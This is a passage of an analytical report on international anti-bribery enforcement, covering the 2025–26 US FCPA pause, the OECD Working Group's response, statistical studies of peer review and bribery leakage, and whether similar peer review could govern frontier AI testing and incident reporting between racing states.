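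The most disputed decision concerned Gautam Adani, one of India's richest businessmen. A November 2024 indictment alleged that Adani and others arranged about $265 million in bribes to win solar energy contracts in India, and misled American investors about the scheme. On 19 May 2026 prosecutors asked a judge in New York to dismiss the case. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) cites media reports that Adani's lawyers had told the department he might invest about $10 billion in the United States and create up to 15,000 jobs if it dropped the charges.

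The judge, Nicholas Garaufis, ordered the department to justify its request and told Adani to disclose any promises. Prosecutors answered that the matter was foreign, that India could handle it better, and that investors had not lost any money. They denied that the investment had influenced them. Adani swore in July that he knew of no promises made in exchange for the dismissal, but acknowledged that his lawyers had suggested the investment might be part of a settlement. If the investment had influenced the decision, that would plainly be the kind of economic consideration that Article 5 forbids. As in the BAE case, a domestic court got answers that the OECD's reviewers had no power to demand.

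The argument that India should handle its own affairs is also hard to reconcile with the Balt case, in which the same department pursued a French company over bribes paid in France. The cases differ in that France was pursuing Balt too and prosecutors charged a Californian over the scheme. But the Adani case also had a solid link to the United States, because Adani's company had raised money from American investors.

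### Cases kept and cases begun

Prosecutors continued to pursue some cases under the law. Zaglin asked a court to dismiss the charges partly because of the president's order. The department replied that the order gave defendants no rights and that it had specifically approved this case for trial, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025). A jury convicted Zaglin in September 2025, and he received eight years in prison. In August 2026 another jury convicted Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker accused of helping a Turkish energy company bribe officials in Ghana, and a judge upheld the verdict in October. That month Charles Finkel, a former executive at the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss security-printing company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a Brazilian tax official, who allegedly received more than $14 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

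The department settled with at least four companies between August 2025 and the third quarter of 2026:

| Company | Home country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | United States | August 2025 | No prosecution; gave up $4.7 million in profits |
| TIGO Guatemala | Guatemala, with a parent in Luxembourg | November 2025 | Deferred prosecution; $118 million |
| Balt | France | March 2026 | No prosecution; gave up profits |
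| Scoular | United States | Third quarter of 2026 | Deferred prosecution; $10 million |

Miller & Chevalier count the first two cases in the table as the only corporate settlements of 2025, the fewest in many years. The choice of cases reflects the guidelines. TIGO Guatemala, a telecommunications company, paid members of the country's Congress every month from 2012 to 2018, partly with cash from a drug trafficker. Scoular, an agricultural company, unintentionally made payments that reached a drug cartel, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ and Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The table covers only two American and two foreign companies, too few to reveal any favouritism towards American ones.

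Most of the convictions are weak evidence of current policy because the cases began before the pause. Prosecutors indicted Berko in 2020, filed a sealed complaint against Finkel in 2022, and indicted Zaglin in 2023. In August 2025, in the first indictment after the pause, prosecutors accused Ramón Rovirosa, a Mexican businessman living in Texas, of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. The department's press release initially said that Rovirosa was alleged to have ties to cartel members, but the department removed the claim a day later. A jury convicted him in December, but the judge acquitted him in April 2026 because prosecutors had not called the translators of important Spanish messages as witnesses. The department has appealed.

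If prosecutors opened few investigations in 2025 and 2026, the effect on convictions may not show until around 2030. A government could cut enforcement sharply and still report respectable totals to the Working Group for several years.

### Fewer investigators

The Justice Department's FCPA unit lost about a third of its prosecutors, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Three more announced in June 2026 that they were leaving, although the department advertised for replacements that month. Blanche said in December 2025 that enforcement "is not slowing down", according to Foley Hoag's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026). Tysen Duva, the new head of the department's Criminal Division, promised the Senate that he would prosecute FCPA violations "firmly but fairly". The hiring notice partly supports these statements, but the loss of staff and the small number of new cases do not.

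The SEC, which enforces the law's civil provisions against listed companies, brought no new FCPA cases in 2025 or the first half of 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Its specialised FCPA unit lost its leaders and effectively ceased to exist. The SEC fined Gautam and Sagar Adani a total of $18 million over the bond sale, but under other securities laws. Part of the decline in FCPA cases is not specific to bribery. Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, estimate that the SEC's overall caseload was also below its historical level, with a slight rebound from April to June 2026.

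Having fewer investigators weakens deterrence even if penalties stay the same. In the earlier example, American prosecutors caught one bribing company in five and had to fine each one more than 150 to outweigh a gain of 30. If they caught only one in ten, they would have to fine each one more than 300, which is three times the value of the contract.

Companies also report their own bribes partly because they fear that prosecutors will find them. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single department-wide policy on companies that report themselves, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026). Leniency is worth less to a company that does not expect to be caught. The number of new self-reports would therefore be a useful early sign of how companies judge that risk, although the reports may stay confidential for years.

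The risk of later prosecution remains a deterrent. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring FCPA charges, so they could charge a bribe paid in February 2025 until February 2030, about 13 months after the next president takes office. The Just Security article reports that compliance officers mentioned this as a reason for caution. The risk probably matters most to large companies that plan that far ahead. Prosecutors would also have little time in those 13 months to build a case that depends on foreign bank records.

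### The Working Group's response

The Working Group discussed the order at its next meeting, from 11 to 14 March 2025. American officials gave an oral update, and other parties expressed concerns about what the order meant for the Convention. The group then asked the United States to report back in June, according to the OECD's public summary. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) cites press reports that some of the concerns were about whether the order broke the Convention. The Justice Department, which was carrying out the pause, did not attend. The United States also postponed its routine update on cases until June.

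An extra report is a mild measure. At the same meeting, the group decided to write to ministers in Norway and Spain about their slow progress, but it recorded no letter to the United States government. The summary attributes the concerns about the United States to "other Parties". In the British case, the group as a whole criticised Britain about a month after the BAE decision and ordered a further examination two months later.

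There were some good reasons to treat the United States differently at first. The order was a month old and explicitly temporary, and the guidelines that would replace it did not yet exist. Britain, by contrast, had already spent years promising a bribery law without passing one. The OECD's *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers* (2025) reports that Switzerland, another active enforcer, received a high-level mission on 16 and 17 June 2025 over long-delayed laws to protect whistleblowers and raise fines. The group has usually reserved stronger measures for old failures, which makes it slow to act against a sudden one.

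The Justice Department attended the next meeting, from 24 to 27 June 2025. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its Criminal Division, reportedly led the delegation, and the agenda included time for a special American report. Blanche had issued the guidelines 15 days before the meeting began and two months before the 180 days ran out. Ethixbase360, which sells compliance services, also remarks on the timing in its *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar*. Having to explain themselves to 45 other parties may have encouraged American officials to finish early. But companies also wanted to know what the rules were, and prosecutors had trials approaching, so the timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced them.

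Most evidence about the group's dealings with the United States since then is indirect. Bonucci and Daniel wrote in August 2026 that the United States had visibly reduced its engagement with the group over the previous year and a half. That suggests the early questioning did not restore the old relationship, but it does not show whether the group tried anything stronger. The group meets again from 8 to 11 December 2026.

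Voting rules may limit what the OECD Working Group on Bribery can do between reviews. According to the OECD, the country under review cannot block a monitoring report, but the group takes its other decisions by consensus. It is unclear which rule would apply to a public statement about the American order. If consensus applied, the United States could block the statement.

### Prosecutors in other countries

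In March 2025 British, French and Swiss prosecutors announced a taskforce against international corruption, which Just Security describes as a response to the American absence. The taskforce gives its members a regular way to share plans and cases, but no common jurisdiction, and they still have to send one another formal requests for evidence. Bonucci and Daniel report that it had not produced any joint cases by August 2026, but seventeen months is not long for a bribery investigation.

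The three countries kept bringing their own cases. France concluded a settlement with help from Estonian and Ukrainian authorities in late 2025, and Swiss prosecutors continued to pursue companies. On 1 May 2026 the Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, with the defence company Ultra Electronics, over bribery in Oman and Algeria. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs. Because such investigations take years, these results show that prosecutors kept working when the Americans stopped, but not that they stepped in to replace them.

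Some governments were also making their laws stricter. In April 2026 Germany introduced a bill to raise the maximum fine on a company for a manager's intentional offence from €10 million to €40 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. The Working Group had asked Germany a year earlier to report sooner on its plans for corporate liability. The group was not the only source of pressure, since the European Union adopted a directive on minimum penalties for corruption, also in April 2026. But the bill shows that a large exporter could consider heavier penalties while American enforcement was falling.

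No government has openly cited the American order as a reason to relax its own enforcement. But governments seldom announce such decisions, and the latest figures comparing all the parties end in 2024. If the prisoner's dilemma describes their incentives correctly, a retreat would probably begin with prosecutors declining to open investigations.

There is also no reliable evidence on whether companies now bribe more. The Just Security article cites anecdotal reports of some companies receiving more requests for bribes from foreign officials since Trump returned to office, but says it is too early for firm conclusions.

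### Penalising the strongest member

The United States has meanwhile imposed a much heavier penalty on another party to the Convention than the Working Group can. On 15 July 2026, after a trade investigation, it put a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil. One stated ground was that Brazil "fails to take sufficient enforcement action to combat bribery and corruption", as quoted by Miller & Chevalier. The United States gave other grounds too, and might well have imposed the tariff without this one. Even so, a penalty of this kind could cost a country more than it gains from tolerating bribery.

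Other parties could in theory use trade measures against the United States, but each would risk retaliation from a much larger market, while all of them would share the benefit of renewed American enforcement. The same problem discourages states from enforcing in the first place. A due diligence warning would avoid a direct trade dispute, but it would depend on banks and buyers treating American companies as riskier, and many of those companies have spent decades building compliance programmes to satisfy American prosecutors.

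A more practical option is for foreign prosecutors to bring cases against American companies that do business in their countries, where laws like the Bribery Act allow it. American prosecutors did the same to European exporters when European governments would not act, but they had more staff and could threaten the companies' access to the world's largest capital market.

The Working Group can still ask American officials detailed questions about dropped cases in its next full review. The United States has already completed Phase 4, so that review will probably not happen until Phase 5.

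## What surveys and statistical studies find

The country cases leave it unclear how much the reviews achieved, because most of the governments were also dealing with a scandal, American prosecutors or a bid to join the EU. Researchers have used surveys and statistical studies, which cover many more countries, to find out whether officials feel pressure from the reviews, whether states punish more bribery and whether companies pay fewer bribes. The last matters most and is the hardest to measure, since companies hide their bribes.

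### The officials in the room

In 2015 a political scientist sent a questionnaire to 192 of the 194 national delegates and OECD staff who had recently taken part in the Working Group. Seventy-four replied, 66 of them delegates. Interviews with 15 delegates and two staff members, held between 2014 and 2020, help explain the answers.

Of the 71 people who answered the question about peer pressure, 54 (76.1%) thought the group exerted it to a large extent or completely. The share for public pressure was 51.4%. Nine in ten of those asked about their own position agreed that they felt under pressure to carry out the group's recommendations. Some delegates admitted to being nervous before their country's review.

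The group also seems to give governments information they could not easily get elsewhere. About 84% of respondents agreed that without the group they would have trouble finding out what other countries were doing about foreign bribery. This information should make lapses harder to hide. However, 28% thought the reports gave an accurate picture only to a limited extent.

In the interviews, delegates most often linked peer pressure to the threat of a repeat review or of measures that people in the reviewed country would notice. A repeat review is embarrassing and takes officials in several ministries away from their normal work. Delegates reported that the threat alone had led some governments to do at least the minimum, though not always enough to satisfy the group.

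Pressure from peer review often doesn't reach beyond the delegate's own ministry. About half the delegates worked for justice ministries, prosecutors or attorneys general. Officials in other ministries, such as finance, had not heard the criticism in Paris and felt less bound by what the group had agreed. One delegate told the government about a negative report, and hardly anyone reacted. This would help to explain why Italy arranged training courses but did not change its penalties.

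Public pressure would influence ministers more directly, but delegates said that voters and journalists in many countries took little interest in bribes paid abroad. A large scandal changes that, and the government can then choose from a published list of reforms. Britain's Bribery Act came about in roughly this way.

Fewer than four in ten of those invited to take the survey replied, and people who took the reviews seriously may have been more likely to do so. Delegates also have a reason to describe the group as formidable, because they cite its reports in arguments with other ministries. This makes their doubts about public pressure more convincing. Officials can also feel strong pressure and still be unable to get any cases prosecuted.

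### Two counts of enforcement

The OECD's figures suggest that enforcement has spread. Figures available by 2021 showed that 21 of the 44 parties at the time had never concluded a foreign bribery case. By the end of 2024, 16 of 46 had never reported a sanction. The two measures differ slightly, but the trend is probably real.

Transparency International's figures suggest that enforcement weakened between 2018 and 2022. The organization put seven countries in its top class of "active" enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022.

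These trends are compatible because the two organisations count different things. The OECD relies on what governments report and adds up every sanction since the Convention took effect. A country that fined one company fifteen years ago still counts as having enforced its law, even if it has opened no case since. Transparency International compares a country's investigations, charges and concluded cases over the previous four years with its share of world exports, so a large exporter needs many more cases than a small one to earn the same grade. More states have enforced their laws at least once, but fewer do so at a rate that matches their trade. The 2022 grades predate the American pause.

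Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, count 259 cases that parties brought from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014. Phase 3, the first round of reviews to concentrate on enforcement, began in 2010. The total rose from 355 cases in the five years before each country's own Phase 3 review to 674 in the five years after.

A steady upward trend would also produce that near-doubling. If the number of cases grew by just under 14% every year, any five-year period would contain about 1.9 times as many as the five years before it. Acorn and Allen also found no clear effect of Phase 3 on enforcement. The rise came from only a few countries, so it is weak evidence about the typical party.

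### A list question in Vietnam

A company that fears prosecution has less reason both to bribe and to admit to bribing. An ordinary survey could therefore show a fall in bribery when companies had only become less honest about it. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tried to avoid this problem with a list question included in a large survey of businesses in Vietnam every year from 2010 to 2016.

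In a list question, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Researchers give a random half of the firms a list of harmless activities and the other half the same list with bribery added. Suppose firms with the short list report 1.60 items on average and firms with the long list report 1.85. Because the two halves differ only by chance, the extra 0.25 comes from the bribery item, which implies that about 25% of firms bribed. A firm's answer reveals that it bribed only if it says that every item on the long list applies.

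This secrecy makes the estimates less precise. In the same invented example, if 500 firms saw each list and their answers typically varied by about one item, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Comparing the change in one group of firms with the change in another, using samples of that size, would double the margin to about 25 points.

Jensen and Malesky compared firms that entered Vietnam before Phase 3 began with firms that entered afterwards. They did this separately for firms from parties to the Convention, which were mostly Japanese and South Korean, and firms from other countries, which were mostly Taiwanese and Singaporean. They used 2010 as the dividing line for every country because the Working Group had already published the full calendar of reviews, so companies could anticipate them.

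About a quarter of all the firms had paid "informal fees" when they registered their business. Before Phase 3 of the peer reviews, firms from countries that were party to the Convention were slightly more likely to pay than firms from other countries. Among firms that arrived later, the share that paid fell by nearly twenty percentage points for those from party countries and rose significantly for those from other countries.

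The fall came from firms whose home countries actively enforced their laws. At the time, Transparency International classed only the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland as active enforcers. Firms from parties with weak enforcement bribed about as much as before. Jensen and Malesky suggest that concern for reputation kept these firms from bribing more, as firms from outside the Convention did. That is possible, but fear of prosecution more easily explains the difference between firms from strong and weak enforcers. If being named in a report were enough to deter companies, Japanese and South Korean firms should have cut back too.

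The comparison also involves different companies before and after 2010. If those most inclined to bribe stopped entering Vietnam, the share that bribed would fall even if no company changed its behaviour. Registration fees are also not the Convention's main concern, and some may be the small facilitation payments that its official notes exempt. Kickbacks on government contracts are much closer to the treaty's purpose. About 19% of firms paid them, but the data did not support a clear conclusion about them.

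Results from other places are mixed. Davis's *The Limits of Evidence-Based Anti-Bribery Law* cites research by Spencer and Gomez, who found that in Ghana, firms from parties to the Convention were less likely to pay bribes or be asked for them. They found no such difference in Eastern Europe.

### Bribes that move to other companies

The rise in bribery among firms outside the Convention surprised the researchers. In a short article for general readers, Jensen and Malesky offered several explanations. Bribery may have been increasing throughout Vietnam. Officials may have demanded more from these firms to replace the income they had lost from firms covered by the Convention. Or the Convention may have driven honest investors away and left some industries less competitive.

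Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) developed the last idea into a formal model of leakage, which occurs when restraint by those bound by a rule leads those outside it to do more of what it forbids. Climate researchers use the term for emissions that increase abroad when one country restricts its own.

The contract worth 100, with a bribe of 20, shows how leakage can happen. Suppose five companies are already bribing for it and an outsider is considering becoming the sixth. Its chance of winning would be one in six, worth 16.7, which is less than the bribe. If two of the five stop bribing because their governments have started to enforce the law, the outsider's chance rises to one in four, worth 25, which is more than the bribe. The outsider now has a reason to bribe, even though its own government has changed nothing.

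In the model, less productive firms are the most likely to take this opportunity, because they have little hope of winning without a bribe. According to Crippa and colleagues' summary, the Vietnamese data fit several of the model's predictions. More productive firms bribed less. After Phase 3 began, the shares of new firms and capital shifted from countries that enforced the Convention towards countries that did not. Firms from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide their bribes by subcontracting to local businesses.

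That last finding makes the earlier survey's results less encouraging, because foreign firms may have started paying some bribes through Vietnamese subcontractors instead of directly. The Duke Center for International Development, at Malesky's university, gives an even more pessimistic summary, saying that bribery by firms from countries outside the convention rose enough to cancel the fall among firms from countries in it. All of this evidence comes from one country, where firms from both groups compete hard.

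Investors seem to have expected something similar after Britain passed the Bribery Act. Davis describes a study by Stefan Zeume, who found that the Act lowered the market value of British companies with business in corrupt countries and raised the value of their direct competitors that were based outside the OECD and had no British connections.

### Counting only cases found abroad

Crippa and colleagues tested the theory worldwide, using a dataset of 1,445 cases of alleged cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They included investigations that have not led to a conviction, because bribery is hard to prove.

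A simple count of each country's cases would make a country look more corrupt once it began enforcing its law, so the study left out the 787 cases that first came to light in the company's home country. Of the other 658, authorities in the bribed official's country found 307, the United States found 231 as a third country, and other third countries found 120.

They then compared countries that had begun Phase 3 with countries that had not, either because their review was still to come or they were outside the Convention. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unreviewed group from the change in the reviewed group over the same years. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the reviews. Their trends did not clearly diverge before Phase 3, which supports this assumption without proving it.

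After Phase 3 began, recorded bribery by firms from reviewed countries fell relative to the others. The effect first appeared in the second year and became consistent after the fourth. After six years, the relative fall was about one case per country per year, or 135% of the 0.74 cases that countries about to be reviewed had averaged.

Bribery cases cannot fall by more than 100%, so the 135% figure cannot describe a fall among reviewed countries' firms alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reviewed countries' average fell from 0.74 cases to 0.24 while the average elsewhere rose from 0.10 to 0.60. The two changes of 0.50 would together shift the gap by 1.00, which is 135% of 0.74. The result may therefore combine a drop in bribery by firms inside the Convention with a shift of bribery to firms outside it.

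Counting only cases found abroad can also make bribery appear to fall when a country's own prosecutors improve. Suppose ten bribes by a country's firms come to light every year, and its own prosecutors are the first to find three of them. The study counts the other seven. If the prosecutors improve after a review and are first to find six, the study counts four. Recorded bribery has fallen by more than 40%, although the firms have not changed their behaviour. Crippa and colleagues argue that prosecutors' activity at home is probably unrelated to whether other countries find a case first. That is doubtful when several authorities are looking for the same bribes, especially as American prosecutors have left some cases to countries that enforce their own laws.

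### Separating the fall from the rise

To separate restraint from leakage, Crippa and colleagues measured how much competition a reviewed country's exporters faced from unreviewed countries in each market. Where exporters have few such rivals, there should be little leakage. For each rival, the researchers multiplied the similarity of the two countries' exports by the rival's share of the market's imports, so a rival with a similarity of 0.8 that supplies 20% of the imports scores 0.16. The level of competition is the sum of these scores across all unreviewed rivals. In their example, Italian exporters face more competition in the Philippines from China than from Germany, because China sells more there.

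They then divided pairs of countries (the company's home and the place where it does business) into three equal groups by level of competition. Bribery cases are rare for any single pair. A pair whose home country had not been reviewed averaged 0.0007 cases a year, or about one case in 1,400 years.

| Competition from unreviewed countries' firms | Change in the gap (cases per year) | Share of the average | Attributed to restraint | Attributed to leakage |
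|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.0007 | 100% | −0.0007 | none |
| Middle third | −0.0010 | 143% | −0.0007 | +0.0003 |
| Highest third | −0.0020 | 286% | −0.0007 | +0.0013 |

In the third of markets with the most competition, the estimated rise in bribery among outsiders is therefore nearly twice the fall among reviewed countries' firms. If these estimates are right, stricter enforcement increased the total number of bribes in those markets.

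The researchers estimated the rise indirectly, by assuming that the fall in the least competitive markets was the same everywhere and attributing the rest of the change to leakage. But markets with strong competition may also have had more bribery to begin with, which would leave more for reviewed countries' firms to cut. In that case, some of the change attributed to leakage would actually be restraint by those firms. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because the figure of 0.0020 could stand for anything between 0.0015 and 0.0025, which would put the leakage at between 1.1 and 2.6 times the fall.

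The paper's appendix gives further reasons for caution. When the researchers left out cases that American authorities had uncovered as a third country, the link between competition and the size of the effect shrank from −0.010 to −0.002 and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead split the markets in half by level of competition, they found no significant effect in the less competitive half, where pure restraint should be easiest to see. The link did remain clear, however, when they excluded cases found in the bribed official's country.

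The data on outsiders are also thin. An appendix table groups the cases found abroad according to the company's home country, and China, with 12, is the only country outside the Convention with more than ten. The table is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the 17 countries it lists have 998 cases in total, while the whole dataset is supposed to contain 658. The direction of the leakage result is plausible, since it fits the theory and the Vietnamese survey, but the estimate of "nearly twice" is much less secure.

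### Reviews or prosecutors?

The start of Phase 3 is a questionable measure of peer review because the 2009 Recommendation, Britain's Bribery Act and the surge in American cases that Brewster describes all came within a few years of it. Phase 3 was also a smaller change from earlier phases than the studies imply, since enforcement was only one of the three subjects the OECD listed for it.

Davis, a law professor at New York University, objects that studies of this kind treat companies as if only their home country could punish them. A Japanese firm that stops bribing may fear American prosecutors, not Japanese ones. Denler raises the same doubt. The comparison groups are also contaminated, because companies react to what happens to their competitors. A company in the comparison group might bribe more when a rival stops, or less when it sees the rival fined. Davis concludes that where so many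 laws overlap, regulators may do better to rely on experience and judgement than on statistical estimates of what works.

Davis (2023), in *International Regulation of Law Enforcement*, adds the legal objection that the Convention's enforcement duties are too vague to establish how strictly a reviewed country must act. In 2019 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, was criticized for pressing the attorney general to let SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company that had paid bribes in Libya, avoid a conviction that might have led to the loss of thousands of jobs. Canadian law had copied Article 5's ban on considering the "national economic interest". Davis finds three reasonable readings of those words. They might forbid a government to consider any economic interest, or only its own country's, or they might let it protect jobs at home as long as it would do the same for jobs abroad.

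Davis also doubts that the article was meant to regulate how much a state prosecutes. If Davis is right, a country could go through Phase 3, prosecute very little and still claim to comply, so it makes little sense to treat all reviewed countries as having the same level of enforcement.

Crippa and colleagues reply that the start of Phase 3 raised companies' risk of punishment, whatever the treaty's exact meaning, and point to the jump from 259 cases to 641. This reasonably answers the legal objection, but it shows only that prosecutions rose when the reviews began, not that the reviews caused the rise.

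A test using the dates of the Phase 2 reviews instead found no effect, so joining the Convention and being reviewed were not enough on their own. But most of those reviews took place before the surge in prosecutions, so this result fits either explanation.

They also found that the fall among reviewed countries' firms remained after they removed the cases that the United States had found as a third country, so the result does not depend on where American prosecutors chose to look. Fear of those prosecutors could still explain the fall, because a French company that stopped bribing out of fear would also pay fewer of the bribes that other countries might have discovered.

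The best test uses the order of the reviews. A worldwide surge in prosecutions would affect all parties at once, whereas an effect of the reviews should appear in each country after its own review. Crippa and colleagues therefore compared reviewed parties only with parties still waiting for Phase 3, and found a similar fall. They warn against reading much into this result because the sample contains only 40 countries. Another problem is that the effect becomes consistent only after the fourth year. By then, even the first countries reviewed had at most three others left for comparison, because 37 of the 40 had begun Phase 3 by the end of 2014.

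The evidence linking stricter enforcement to less bribery by the companies it covers is therefore stronger than the evidence that peer review has a separate effect. The Vietnamese survey is consistent with this, since the fall in bribery came from firms whose governments prosecuted. The reviews may still have contributed by persuading some of those governments to act, but the statistics cannot show how much.

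The American pause could eventually help to separate the effect of the reviews from that of prosecution, because the reviews continued while the most active prosecutor cut back. If companies from reviewed countries begin to bribe more, that would suggest that prosecution had deterred more bribery than the reviews had. But American authorities were the first to find more than a third of the cases that Crippa and colleagues counted. With fewer American investigators, fewer bribes will come to light, so the number of known cases could fall even if bribery rose.

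## Could peer review restrain states racing to build advanced AI?

Throughout the Working Group's reviews, prosecutors, above all in the United States, could also punish companies from other countries. Reviews of AI safety would start with much less support from prosecutors, and the states under review would be competing for something far more valuable than an export order.

In an AI race, states try, mostly through their companies, to build more capable AI before their rivals do. Safety work takes time, so each government has a reason to let its own developers skip some of it. The main competitors are the United States and China. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,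 Bessent says* (2026).

Peer reviewers need a rule they can check, and they could not check a ban on racing because they could not say how fast is too fast. A more workable rule would require each state to make its developers test their most capable models ("frontier models") for dangerous abilities before release, and report serious incidents before and after release. Reviewers would examine the government, as they do for bribery. They would ask whether it has such a law, whether any authority has the staff and powers to apply it, and what that authority did when a company released an untested model. States could comply with this rule and still race, but they could no longer gain time by skipping the tests.

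### What exists at the end of 2026

The OECD already runs a reporting system for AI, but it covers companies, not states. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who was following it, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Since February 2025, companies have described their own practices in a standard form, which the OECD publishes in full. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what they write.

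By 19 November 2026 it had published 60 reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each sent two, and the list also included a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. No organisation in China had sent one. When a new version of the form came out in May, OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete it. Only about 20 of them had a new report on the list by 19 November, and the French developer Mistral AI was not among them. The system collects answers to a questionnaire, as a bribery review does, but it has none of the review's later steps.

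Several governments also have institutes that test AI models, and these belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 with the United States, but not China, among its founding members. The institutes compare ways of testing models but do not examine one another's governments. If states did agree to peer review on AI, they would probably send staff from these institutes as reviewers.

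On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive test results, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak.

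The Paris Call is about as vague as the 1994 Recommendation on bribery, but the Recommendation provided for regular reviews, and the Paris signatories set up none. In that respect, AI diplomacy is behind where anti-bribery diplomacy was in 1994.

Other leaders have asked for more. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before release and want UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". Türkiye's foreign minister also signed, a reminder that governments can sign such a call without committing to much.

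UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

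A year looks too short, because governments needed more than three years to get from the bribery recommendation to the treaty, even with the United States pushing for an agreement. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

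The United States and China, the two main rivals, have begun to deal with each other directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent reported after Shenzhen that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nobody is in place to check whether the two countries keep these promises.

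Binding rules on advanced AI exist only in domestic and EU law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These laws are close to the rule that a peer review would check, but no foreign official has a right to ask California or the EU how well they enforce them.

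### Market access as a penalty

Some researchers would use trade restrictions as a penalty from the start. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. The proposal draws partly on the Financial Action Task Force and its grey list.

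*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers a similar body and counts the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of getting states to join among its problems. Experience with the Anti-Bribery Convention suggests two more. A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI models would require records from every supplier, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a pump whether an engineer designed it with such a model. And excluding a country from a market works best when that country would lose more than the countries excluding it, so it would probably work better on Brazil than on the United States.

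### How the two problems compare

The entries on AI in this table are partly inference, since no state has yet gone through such a review.

| Condition | Foreign bribery | Testing and reporting on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Rarely, because payer and official both hide it | Sometimes for released models, hardly ever for internal ones |
| Is there an agreed legal duty? | Yes, since 1999 | Only in domestic and EU law |
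| Are the main rivals members? | Most large exporters, but not China or India | The United States and China have signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call |
| Does anyone punish foreign companies? | Several countries' prosecutors | The EU can fine companies that sell there |
| How much does a breach gain? | A contract | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Can the harm be undone? | In part, through fines, confiscation or a new tender | Probably not once a dangerous model has spread |
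| How long does a review take? | Nine months, in a cycle of up to ten years | The same review would span several model releases |

An AI model is easier for outsiders to check than a bribe, as long as the developer releases it. A testing institute in London or Tokyo can open an account and try to make the model help with a cyberattack, without asking anyone's permission. But a developer can use a powerful model internally for months, leaving foreign institutes nothing to test. The Paris Call asks developers to be able to shut models down during training and internal use, so it evidently treats internal use as dangerous too.

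A test also shows only what the model does. If an institute finds that a released model gives dangerous help, the developer may have skipped the tests, run them badly, or run them well and released the model anyway. Reviewers would still need the company's records and the regulator's files to tell which.

The European AI Act is the nearest equivalent to the FCPA. It applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Fines this large are promising, since the small FCPA fines of the early years had little effect. But a developer can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe, whereas a company already listed in New York when it paid a bribe could not easily escape the FCPA. A model built for a government's own use might never reach any market.

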